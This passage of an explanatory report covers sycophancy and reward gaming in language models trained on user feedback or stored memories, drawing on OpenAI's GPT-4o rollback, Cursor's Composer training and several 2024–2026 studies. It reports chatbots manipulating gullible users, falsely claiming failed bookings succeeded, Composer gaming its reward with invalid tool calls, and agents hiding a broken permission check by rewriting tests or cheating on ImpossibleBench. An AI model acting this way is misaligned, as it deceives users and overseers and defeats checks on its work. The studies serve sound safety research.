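OpenAI could measure how much the ratings mattered by retraining the model with the same update minus the new reward and comparing the two versions. Neither account reports such a test. The episode is therefore strong evidence that ordinary release checks can miss sycophancy, but weaker evidence that thumbs ratings produce it. A controlled experiment on feedback training can test the cause more directly.

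### New checks and later scores

After the withdrawal, OpenAI committed to treating problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when it can't measure them precisely and the A/B results look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, promised to give more weight to expert testing, and planned to let volunteers try some models early. It also said it would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

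OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, a safety report published with the model in August 2025, reports that the company also changed its training by scoring answers for sycophancy on conversations resembling real use and including the score in the reward. On a fixed set of prompts, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy (lower is better), GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early tests with real users, the fast model gave sycophantic answers less often than the latest GPT-4o, by 69 per cent among free users and 75 per cent among paying ones.

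These are large reductions, but the card does not say whether the same grader supplied both the training reward and the test scores. If it did, the model may partly have learned what that grader scores highly. OpenAI also continued to learn from users' behaviour through GPT-5's router, which chooses which model answers a question. The router's training signals include users' preferences and when they switch models.

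OpenAI's more recent system cards give less information about sycophancy. The safety sections of *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), which covers ChatGPT's new default models, contain no sycophancy score. Neither do the sections on model safety, health and alignment in *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). All three cards report on emotional reliance, measured as the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's policies in long conversations with simulated users. OpenAI introduced an emotional reliance evaluation in October 2025, in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*.

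Emotional reliance overlaps with sycophancy, but a model could avoid encouraging dependence and still tell a doctoral student that a weak abstract is excellent. OpenAI may well run sycophancy tests without publishing the results, but outsiders can't tell from these sections whether ChatGPT has become more or less sycophantic since GPT-5. OpenAI also warns that scores from different cards are generally not comparable because its policies, graders and datasets change, which is a company-wide form of evaluation drift.

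In August 2026, OpenAI again released a model after its tests disagreed. GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor on the offline self-harm evaluation, but OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses in online experiments. OpenAI said it would keep monitoring the model and investigate the discrepancy. The online evidence was more relevant than in April 2025, because OpenAI looked for bad responses as well as signs that users were happy.

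### Cursor's autocomplete

The Tab feature in Cursor's editor predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how the company trained the model in 2025 on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. At the time, the model handled more than 400 million requests a day.

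In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Training therefore favours showing a suggestion only if its chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. The average reward is 0.15 for a suggestion with a 40 per cent chance and −0.15 for one with a 10 per cent chance. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's length and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

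The training method requires data from the version of the model being updated, so Cursor has to release each new version before it can collect data for the next step. Each round of release and collection took one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. If both are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and programmers benefited mainly from fewer unwanted interruptions.

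### Learning from kept code

Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, its coding agent, which edits files and runs commands. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described a five-hour cycle in which Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current model and retrains it. Before releasing the new version, Cursor runs automatic tests, including its own CursorBench, to check for any significant decline.

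In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3 per cent. Jackson and colleagues do not give the number of users, the original rates or margins of error, so it's hard to judge how reliable these modest gains are. Cursor has also released newer models since then, including the one described in *Introducing Composer 2.5*.

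Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores without helping anyone. One was to make invalid tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. The agent has to call tools to read files or run commands, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. If a task has a 20 per cent chance of success, with a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure, a real attempt earns −0.6 on average, while an invalid call brings no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

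The other problem was that Composer could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the user a clarifying question instead, because part of the reward depended on the edits it made. Some clarifying questions are useful, but nothing in the reward stopped Composer from asking too many. The rate of editing would have fallen sharply if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

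A reward of zero for making no suggestion works well in Tab, because the programmer loses little. But someone who asks Composer to fix a bug still has the bug after a broken tool call or a needless question.

### What each signal can miss

Flattery is less likely to get a programmer to keep code than to get a user to give a thumbs-up. A rating reflects how someone feels about an answer, often before they have relied on it. A programmer who keeps an edit usually has to use it, and may delete it when the program crashes, even if the model praised their question.

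An agent can raise the share of edits that users keep by attempting only easy ones. If it edits code for all 100 requests it receives and users keep 80 of the edits, the rate is 80 per cent. If it edits code for only the 60 easiest requests and users keep 54, the rate rises to 90 per cent, although the agent has helped fewer people. Users can also keep code because they haven't read it closely. If the agent confidently but falsely reports that it has fixed a bug, the user may not send a dissatisfied follow-up message, at least until the bug returns.

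Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder with real users than on a benchmark, because people trying to get work done are less forgiving. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. The GPT-4o update shows that this condition is hard to meet. Users in the A/B test appeared to like the model, and the problem became clear only after the full release. Cursor's users also gave no clear warning about the model's clarifying questions, since the company found that problem by tracking how often the agent edited code.

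Frequent releases let developers correct mistakes sooner but leave less time to find them before each release. Cursor, at its fastest, could have released 19 versions of Composer in the four days between the start of OpenAI's GPT-4o release and the start of its withdrawal. Expert testers could not spend days with each version, so automatic tests and monitoring have to catch most problems, and they can catch only those that someone thought to measure.

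### The same feedback with one user

Jackson and colleagues train on data from Cursor's whole user base, yet they describe the training signal as noisy and say they need large batches to make progress. An agent that learns from one person has far less data to average out accidental clicks and bad moods.

Testing whether an update had helped a single user would also be hard. Suppose a programmer keeps 80 per cent of an agent's edits, and an update raises this by 2.28 per cent, as in Cursor's test, to about 81.8 per cent. A standard comparison would need about 7,300 edits from each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. At 20 edits a day, split between the two versions, that would take two years. Detecting an improvement from 80 to 90 per cent would take about 20 days. One user's feedback is therefore enough to detect large changes, but not changes as small as those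 Cursor measures. Cursor expects longer tasks to bring less frequent but clearer feedback, because users will judge a finished result. Clearer feedback would also help an individual's agent, though each judgment would take longer to collect.

Averaging over many people removes noise but not a bias they share. If most people rate agreeable answers slightly higher, collecting more ratings teaches the model this preference more reliably. Training on pooled ratings would then make the model more agreeable even for people who want criticism, while an agent adapted to one such person could remain critical. OpenAI responded to the GPT-4o episode partly by planning more personalization, including a choice of default personalities and feedback that would directly change a user's own conversations.

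A mistake in a personal agent affects only its user, but it may go unnoticed for longer. OpenAI noticed its mistake with the GPT-4o update within days because so many people were using the same model. Someone whose agent gradually stops criticizing them has no other users to compare experiences with, and may be pleased with its work.

If the operator applies the same update rule to a million personal agents, many of them could become sycophantic separately, and the operator would have no single release to withdraw. To check for this, the operator could give the same flawed abstracts to the unadapted agent and a sample of adapted ones, then compare how often each points out the flaws. The operator would not need to read anyone's conversations, and results from thousands of agents could reveal a shared drift too small to detect in any one of them.

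## Training on user approval: manipulation and preference capture

It is unclear how much of the sycophancy in the GPT-4o episode came from users' ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already run a cleaner test in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, training models only on the approval of simulated users.

### Four ways to please a user

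The experiment uses four kinds of conversation in which a bad answer might please the user. In therapy conversations, users describe a temptation, such as gambling or theft, and hope for encouragement. Other users want to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or show, but the booking tool always fails and they cannot see the error. A third group asks whether to try something risky, such as smoking. Those who try it enjoy it and may rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The last group asks political questions that reveal their views.

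Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, played most of the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability Llama gave each one. For example, if Llama gave 8 a probability of 50 per cent, 9 a probability of 30 per cent and 4 a probability of 20 per cent, the average would be 7.5.

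The chatbot was another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which behaved well in nearly all of these conversations before the experiment. In each round of training, it held new conversations, and the system labelled the highest-rated sixteenth as good and the lowest-rated sixteenth as bad. From 160 conversations, that gives ten examples of each. These labels stand in for the occasional thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) then made the good replies more likely and the bad ones less likely. Unlike DPO, KTO can learn from ratings of single replies, which are all that a thumbs button provides.

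Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. One simulated user, a pharmacist with a scratch-card habit, was thinking of taking medicine from work to sell. The trained chatbot compared this to a temporary loan and told her how to hide it. The chatbot also often claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. It left out the drawbacks of risky activities and agreed with extreme political views. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar behaviour.

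### Singling out the 2 per cent

Most people who tell a therapist about a gambling problem would not approve if the therapist encouraged them to gamble, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Some were "gameable", meaning that they could be led to approve of a harmful reply, and the rest rated such replies badly. The chatbot could read a short profile of each user, which described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the therapist and the others as independent.

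Even when only 2 per cent of users were gullible enough to approve of harmful advice, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving appropriate advice to everyone else, including otherwise similar users with the same problem. This behaviour earned the most approval, because harmful advice to the other 98 per cent would have lowered the chatbot's ratings.

The way the system selected examples may have contributed by over-representing gameable users. If it took the top sixteenth (6.25 per cent) of all conversations pooled together, the 2 per cent of users who were gameable could have supplied up to about a third of the good examples. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in real products may have a similar effect if people with strong reactions use them more.

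In follow-up tests with equal numbers of gameable and other users, the chatbot learned to tell them apart without the word "gullible", using an arbitrary clue, a liking for red or blue. It also learned to distinguish them during a conversation when their opening situations were identical, though with many mistakes. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of those with the others. People who would never reward bad advice can still receive it if the model misjudges them.

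Williams and colleagues expect these effects to be worse with a separate adapter for each user. An adapter trained on one gameable person would not have to tell that person apart from other users, and no one else's ratings would count against the harmful advice. However, they did not test individual adapters, and their experiment used far more conversations than one user could supply.

### Extra safety training and a filter

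One of the two ways Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm was to mix standard safety examples into the training data. This had little effect on the therapy chatbot's behaviour, even when the safety examples made up 75 per cent of the data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on published tests, so a developer relying on those tests could have thought the problem was solved. Without the safety examples, training on approval often left the scores on tests of sycophancy and toxicity unchanged. When only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the scores were the same as before training.

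The other defence was to have GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and remove those it judged harmful before training. The researchers tried several versions of this filter, including one that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every case.

In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The chatbot instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter often missed this, although its instructions explained that users could not see the errors and that hiding an error was deceptive. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed most of the openly harmful examples, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the remaining borderline ones.

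When the researchers asked a trained model to reason before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, so reading its reasoning would not have been a reliable check either.

The researchers used small models from 2024 and chose situations in which they expected trouble. The booking tool failed every time, which real ones don't, and the ratings didn't come from real people. The experiment shows that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in products.

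### Evidence from real users

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested training on approval with real users of Meta's chatbot. Users could react to a message with a heart, and did so for about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a model to predict these hearts and used its predictions as one of three rewards, alongside helpfulness and safety. They then compared three versions of the chatbot, each on at least a million prompts.

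| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The weights for helpfulness and safety were 0.7 and 0.3 throughout. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive a heart, because people often leave one at the end of a pleasant conversation. The version with the highest weight on hearts began to say goodbye for no reason, sometimes turn after turn. According to the paper's introduction, hearts rose by up to 28 per cent while helpfulness and safety remained stable, but in its results, that version's helpfulness score fell by 16 per cent and its safety score also fell.

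The trained versions were also more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Needless goodbyes are much less serious than encouraging theft. Han and colleagues did not test whether the chatbot treated vulnerable people differently, so their results support the general mechanism, in which a model learns whatever behaviour is associated with approval, but not the specific finding about the 2 per cent.

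*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, provides more direct evidence on harmful conversations. The researchers used an automatic classifier to find conversations with Claude that might distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, fewer than one in a thousand had a severe risk of distorting beliefs, which was the most common severe problem. In a separate set of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of these distortions had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

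The pattern changed when the conversation showed that harm had occurred. Users who had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had written and then regretting it, gave fewer thumbs-up than average, while users who had adopted false beliefs gave more. Approval can therefore reveal harm that users recognize, but may reward harm they don't. The researchers could not see how the same people would have rated a better answer, and users who choose to give ratings may not be typical.

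### Whose preferences count

Williams and colleagues call what they observed "feedback gaming" because their chatbot mostly exploited preferences users already had. An agent could also raise its score by changing those preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examine that possibility mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.

Developers usually train an AI system to maximize a fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function depend on the user's state of mind, which can change over time and which the system can affect. The developer must then decide which state of mind to use when evaluating each action.

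In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first he hates them and values each exposure at −100. A single exposure turns him into a believer who values each further one at +100. Suppose the system shows him three:

by his initial preferences: −100 − 100 − 100 = −300

by his preferences at the time: −100 + 100 + 100 = +100

by his final preferences: +100 + 100 + 100 = +300

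The same three actions are very bad, modestly good or very good, depending on which version of Bob judges them. A system trained on his reactions at the time would score higher by converting him if there were at least three steps. A system judged only by the final Bob would score higher by converting him even if there were only one.

Carroll and colleagues liken click-maximizing recommendation systems to the second calculation, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. They liken ordinary training on human ratings to the third, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have changed their minds.

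Using only the initial preferences removes the reward for converting Bob but causes other problems. If he already believes in conspiracies when the system learns his preferences, the system is rewarded for keeping him a believer, even if he would later have changed his mind. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to become a poet but will hate being one. A system that follows his initial wish will push him into poetry and keep him there.

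Shortening the period over which the system earns rewards does not reliably reduce manipulation either. It removes the incentive for slow persuasion but can encourage influence that earns an immediate reward and does harm later. Clickbait, for example, attracts a click today but reduces the reader's trust in the site. OpenClaw-RL scores an answer by the user's next message, so training gives the agent little incentive to change someone's taste over several weeks but some incentive to flatter them now.

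### An easier criterion

A revised rubric can create the same incentive in an agent that writes abstracts. Suppose the doctoral student wants each abstract to quote the result that best supports the paper's main claim. The agent manages this 60 per cent of the time. It could instead tell her that readers skim abstracts and that any number from the results will do. Suppose this persuades her 30 per cent of the time, after which the agent meets the easier criterion 95 per cent of the time. If she isn't persuaded, its chance of success stays at 60 per cent. Then

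no attempt: 0.60

attempt: 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.285 + 0.420 = 0.705

On the final rubric, trying to persuade her raises the success rate from 60 to 70.5 per cent, although the agent has become no better at choosing results. Even if the attempt annoyed her, it would still raise the overall success rate unless her annoyance lowered the rate after a failed attempt from 60 to 45 per cent or less.

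If the agent tries again on every task until she gives in, and each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of working, there is an 83 per cent chance that she will have accepted the easier criterion by the fifth task. The expected success rate on that task is then about 89 per cent. A chart of the agent's scores would show steady improvement, as it would if the agent were learning.

The result is different if drafts are judged by her original criterion. If an abstract written to the easier standard meets the original one 20 per cent of the time, an attempt to persuade her lowers the success rate to 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.60, or 48 per cent. A developer could also count a draft as successful only if it met both criteria. The agent would then gain nothing by persuading her, but it would also get no credit for following her if she had good reasons to drop the original criterion.

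If an agent's messages vary and training rewards the score on the user's final rubric, messages that make the user less demanding will become more common, even if the agent has no plan to manipulate her. TAHI's DPO training does not use the rubric score, so it lacks this direct incentive. But a developer who tries several versions of an agent and keeps the one that scores highest on users' final rubrics applies a similar pressure, even without training on the score.

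Developers may also have aims of their own. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for individual models but warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts users' preferences towards what is commercially or politically valuable and then appears only to be serving their wishes.

### Capture without an incentive

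Preference capture can also happen when the agent isn't rewarded for changing anyone's mind. Suppose the student would be equally happy with abstracts that open with a problem or with a result. In her first session she happens to keep a draft that opens with the problem, and the agent records this as a preference. It opens the next 19 abstracts the same way, and she accepts them all. The record contains 20 acceptances of one style and none of the other, which looks like strong evidence of a preference she never had. The agent could avoid this by occasionally trying the other opening, though she might like some of those drafts less.

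Drafts can also shape a person's taste directly, since people form some preferences by reacting to what they see. The evidence for this comes from writing assistants that don't adapt to individuals. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o-mini. About half of those with access let the model write much of the text, while the others used it lightly or not at all.

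The share of essays that took no side was 69 per cent higher among heavy users than among people without access. Heavy users also found their essays less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied as people who had written alone. Training an agent on their satisfaction would therefore do little to change its behaviour.

But the heavy users chose to rely on the model, so the random assignment does not make them comparable with the people who had no access. People without a firm view about money may have been more willing to let a model write for them. The researchers also analysed what the essays argued and did not establish whether the writers' opinions had changed.

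Abdulhai and colleagues' second experiment avoids the problem of self-selection by starting from finished text. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 students wrote essays about self-driving cars and revised them after comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same first drafts and comments to three language models. The students had made small changes in varied directions, but the models' changes were larger and all moved the essays in a similar direction. For general revisions, the models cut pronouns by 40 to 60 per cent, while the students changed the frequency of every part of speech by less than 5 per cent.

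Revisions sometimes changed a text's meaning even when the instruction was to correct only the grammar. One student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so America was perhaps not ready for them. In Claude Haiku's revision, the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and the student looked forward to when the country could introduce the cars efficiently.

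An adapting agent could then learn from its own changes. Suppose the student overlooks a change the agent made, or accepts it because it reads smoothly. A system that trains on final drafts, as TAHI does, treats that change as her preference and becomes more likely to make similar ones. Comparing the final draft with her earlier writing would reveal some of these changes, but it would also flag changes she was glad to have.

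Abdulhai and colleagues also cite research suggesting that people have begun to use language models' phrases when they speak. That would be a change in the people as well as the text, but picking up phrases is very different from changing what one values.

### Teaching and legitimate influence

Good teachers change what their students want. The student's supervisor may persuade her to prefer a modest claim to an impressive one, and she may be grateful later. Carroll and colleagues accept that influence can be the main benefit of a tutoring or therapy system, so banning all influence would be a mistake. It is hard, however, to find a test that permits the supervisor's advice but not the agent's argument for an easier criterion.

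Requiring the student's approval beforehand would rule out much of teaching, because a beginner often can't yet see the value of what she is about to learn. Relying on her approval afterwards would permit too much, because people may approve of a change or not regret it once it has happened. Bob approves of his conversion after the fact, and most of the Claude users who had adopted false beliefs showed no regret in the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied.

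Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter test, which they call unambiguous desirability. A system passes if its behaviour is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might come to hold:

value of acting, judged by θ ≥ value of doing nothing, judged by θ, for every θ

Here θ stands for one possible state of mind. The test rules out converting Bob, because the original Bob objects. It would also rule out the supervisor's advice if the student thought, before the advice, that modest claims would harm her career. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that in many situations doing nothing may be the only behaviour that passes. They compare eight objectives for a system that can change preferences, and find that each either permits influence people would not want or is too cautious to be useful.

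Comparing the student with how she would have developed without the agent does not require her approval. But an agent held to that standard could never improve on her natural development. That development is also hard to determine, because without the agent she might have learned from her supervisor, a textbook or another chatbot.

It may be more practical to judge how the influence works. The supervisor, for example, gives accurate reasons, mentions the disadvantages and lets the student refuse. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) takes a related approach in experiments on public policy, finance and health. It measures how often a model uses manipulative techniques separately from whether participants' beliefs and behaviour change, since either can happen without the other.

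A test of methods would catch the chatbot that lied about bookings. It would be less likely to catch the agent that argues for an easier criterion, because people do skim abstracts and the student is free to disagree. It could also miss capture by habit, in which the agent makes no argument.

The agent's argument is suspect mainly because the agent gains from persuading the student, whether or not she benefits. A developer could reduce this incentive by scoring the agent on the criteria the student held before it argued for a change. If she adopted a new criterion, the agent would follow it from the next task onwards, but its reward for earlier tasks would not rise.

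Under that arrangement, the easier criterion would still raise the agent's scores on later tasks. The developer would have to exclude those gains as well, perhaps by continuing to score a sample of drafts against the old criterion. Even then, removing the incentive would not show that a change was good for her. To judge that, she would need to see what had changed, hear the case against it and be able to reverse it.

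### Whether anyone has measured capture over time

None of these studies measures preference capture by a personal agent over a long period. Sharma and colleagues analysed conversations one at a time and could not follow users from one to the next. Participants in Abdulhai and colleagues' study wrote a single essay with a model that did not learn from them. TAHI's agents adapted to individuals, but the study did not test whether users' tastes changed.

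To test directly whether agents shape what users like, researchers could randomly assign each new user an agent that starts with one of two styles, such as abstracts that open with the problem or with the main result. The agents would then adapt as normal. After six months, the users would choose between unlabelled abstracts written by other people. Random assignment should make the two groups' original tastes similar on average, so if each group tended to prefer the style its agent had started with, the agents had probably shaped those preferences.

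If 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other preferred abstracts that open with the problem, about 95 people per group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the figures were 55 and 45 per cent, each group would need about 390 people.

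## Stored memories and sycophancy: four sets of experiments

A stored note can change an agent's judgment as early as the next session. When OpenAI reviewed the GPT-4o update, it had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases. Researchers have since tested this effect in four sets of experiments, nearly all of which change only the model's context.

### Advice from a chatbot that knows the user

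*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations. For two weeks, 38 US college students took their everyday questions to a chatbot running GPT-4.1 Mini. Each student sent an average of 90 messages in one continuous conversation. The researchers then gave five models either a student's whole conversation or a memory profile distilled from it, and asked them for advice on personal dilemmas. An LLM judge checked whether the advice pointed out any wrongdoing by the person asking.

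Compared with advice given without any context, memory profiles raised agreement by 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 per cent for GPT-4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout's agreement rose by 25 per cent when it was given the whole conversation, but did not change significantly when it was given the profile. GPT-5.1's agreement did not change significantly with either.

Some of the increase in agreeableness had nothing to do with the user. Synthetic conversations unrelated to any student made Llama 4 Scout 15 per cent more agreeable and Gemini 9 per cent. More than half of Llama's total increase may therefore come from having any conversation in its context.

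Jain and colleagues measured the mirroring of political views separately. The students rated, on a four-point scale, how closely two models' political explanations reflected their own views. Mirroring rose by about a quarter to half a point, but only when the model could infer those views from the conversation. The students rated GPT-4.1 Mini's understanding of their politics as at least somewhat accurate in 71 per cent of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4's in 45 per cent. Deleting political remarks from memory might therefore reduce mirroring, but it would probably not change the excessive agreement in personal advice.

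### Memories that supply a wrong answer

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models ready-made memories, about ten per user, and then a question. In 200 cases, the question called for an objective answer, but a memory recorded a belief or identity that favoured a different one. Another 200 cases tested leakage, in which a memory from one part of the user's life affects an unrelated answer. The last 100 questions could not be answered properly without the memories, so a model could not do well overall by ignoring them all.

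The instructions for the test's sycophancy judge, which *Memadapter* (2026) reprints, allow a model to personalize style, tone or format, but count changes to facts or morals as sycophancy. The median model failed 97.8 per cent of the sycophancy cases, 53 per cent of the leakage cases and 16.5 per cent of the cases that needed memory.

Pulipaka and colleagues describe three kinds of sycophantic failure. A model may endorse a belief stored in the memories, confirm the user's self-image, or defer to the user's claimed expertise. Average failure rates for the three kinds ranged from 92 to 95 per cent.

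These rates are higher than a user would meet in a single answer, because a case counted as failed if any one of three answers failed. If each answer had the same chance p of failing, independently of the others, then

1 − (1 − p)³ = 0.978, so p ≈ 0.72

The true figure would be higher than 72 per cent if some questions were harder than others. Pulipaka and colleagues also searched for combinations of memories and questions on which models failed, so the results describe difficult cases rather than everyday use. But the memories do seem to cause the failures, because swapping them at random between cases cut leakage to between a half and a twelfth of its original rate, and removing them substantially reduced sycophancy.

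Researchers at Writer, a company that makes AI tools for businesses, also found leakage. When they recorded that a user's favourite book was *Station Eleven* and then asked for a best-selling dystopian book, models became far more likely to name *Station Eleven* (TechCrunch, *How memory tools can make AI models worse*, 2026). The research appears in two versions of *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026). In the workshop version, creative answers matched an irrelevant stored preference 87 to 91 per cent of the time with memory systems, compared with 47 to 55 per cent when the model had the earlier conversation in its context.

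That range does not cover every system. Zep, the company behind one of the systems tested, reprints figures of 57 to 58 per cent for its own product in its reply, *Sycophancy is a design choice*. Zep also argues that recommending a favourite dystopian novel to someone who wants one is useful personalization. That is fair when the user asks for a recommendation, but the answer to a question about which books sell best does not depend on who asks it.

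Writer's other paper, *The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026), tested mistaken beliefs about finance. It gave eight models questions about companies, each with a known answer, and a realistic note about the user that pointed to a different answer. For example, one question was how many days Amazon took to pay its suppliers, and the note described a simplified formula that the user's team preferred.

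With such notes in the prompt, accuracy on the FinanceBench questions fell from 87 to 49 per cent for GPT-5.2, from 89 to 55 for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 83 to 24 for Gemini 3 Pro. With harmless notes, such as a preference for two decimal places, all three scored 83 per cent. Most models lost less accuracy when a user openly rejected their answer and proposed a wrong one. GPT-5.2 stayed at 87 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro fell only to 71.

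The models often failed to mention that a note had influenced them. Writer's *How personalized context quietly degrades AI accuracy* (2026) reports that on a second test, in which models had to find the documents themselves, most did not mention the influence in over 90 per cent of their errors. The paper's table, however, shows this for only four of the eight models when the note came from a memory tool. An analyst who reads only the final number would have no reason to check it.

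The Amazon formula may be fine for the team's own reports. An answer that gave both figures and explained the difference would respect the user's preference without hiding the standard result.

### What a memory system leaves out

These ready-made notes show how models use a bad memory, but not how it gets stored. Bensal and colleagues included the storage step in the full version of their study. A simulated user asserted a misconception, for example that adenine pairs with uracil in DNA, and an assistant corrected it. One of three commercial memory systems then processed the conversation. Later, a model received the stored memories and a multiple-choice question on the subject.

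The researchers counted how often a model that had answered correctly without any context switched to the user's wrong option. On science and medical questions, the rate never exceeded 15 per cent. On moral dilemmas with two possible answers, it was much higher:

| Model | Whole conversation | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1 | 41.0 | 34.6 | 17.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6 | 40.2 | 22.3 | 15.9 |
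| Qwen 3.5 | 6.4 | 55.3 | 47.9 | 21.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.2 | 69.8 | 61.1 | 31.8 |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 9.1 | 46.7 | 30.6 | 17.3 |

All figures are percentages. The whole conversation contained both the user's mistake and the assistant's correction. Mem0's standard instructions, which Zep quotes, restrict it to extracting memories from the user's messages, so it stores the user's claim as a fact and leaves out the assistant's objection.

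Further tests with GPT-5.2 support this explanation. When the assistant challenged the user instead of agreeing, Zep's rate fell from 24.8 to 15.7 per cent, while Mem0's barely fell, from 43.7 to 42.1. But when the user admitted the mistake, Mem0's rate dropped to 6.9 per cent, because the correction was in the user's own words.

Zep attributes much of the effect to the experiment's design. The prompts used with the memory systems included an instruction to answer "based solely on the evidence in the memories", while the prompt used with the whole conversation had no equivalent. Zep has a commercial interest in this argument, but the objection is reasonable. Bensal and colleagues' own comparison answers part of it. With a minimal prompt in both conditions, the rate on moral questions was still 27.7 per cent with memories and 12.6 per cent with the conversation. The instruction made the effect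 somewhat larger, but most of the difference came from what the memories contained.

### Errors in writing and errors in acting

Language models can also write overly broad notes when the user has made no mistake. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) studied six frontier models, five of them versions of Claude. Liang also led the PAHF study. Each agent completed a harmless task, wrote a note about it, and then started a new session in which the note was out of place.

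The paper separates two kinds of error by comparing the situations that each step covers. Let sc(H) be the situations in which the lesson of the original interaction holds, and sc(m) those that the wording of the memory covers. Then

error in writing: sc(m) includes situations outside sc(H)

error in acting: the agent applies the memory in a situation outside both sc(H) and sc(m)

Suppose a user tells an agent not to ask before deleting old files, and the agent later makes a payment without asking. If the agent's stored note says "do not ask for confirmation", the error was in writing the note, because it also covers payments. If the note is limited to old files, the error was in acting on it. A raw transcript preserves the user's original words, so any misuse of it is an error in acting.

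In the first experiment, agents did routine coding tasks such as deleting an out-of-date to-do list. When the agents asked for confirmation, the user told them to stop asking. The agents later faced simulated high-stakes tasks in which one check would have revealed a problem. In the second experiment, users described a painful event and asked for kindness, or complained that uncritical feedback had harmed them. The agents then judged the users' poems, arguments and mathematics.

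In the third set of experiments, agents repaired outdated tests for correct code, then faced the reverse case, in which a correct test had caught broken code. They also attempted ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating.

| Later behaviour | Model | No memory | Own notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts without a needed check | Sonnet 4.6 | under 1 | 66–81 |
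| Acts without a needed check | Opus 4.7 | under 1 | 35–58 |
| Prefers the user's weaker poem | Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 55 |
| Finds flaws in sound arguments | Opus 4.7 | about 1 | 60 |
| Hides a broken safeguard | Sonnet 5 | 3 | 82 |
| Cheats on ImpossibleBench | Opus 4.8 | 29 | 74 |
| Cheats on ImpossibleBench | Fable 5 | 18 | 19 |

These are percentages of cases. The notes stopped agents from interrupting the user, and also led them to skip checks that they could have run on their own and that the user had never objected to. In one of the software cases, a faulty permission check gave administrator rights to unknown users. Agents with notes hid the fault in 33 of 60 attempts, usually by rewriting the test to expect the wrong result. Agents without memory hid it in none of their 15 attempts.

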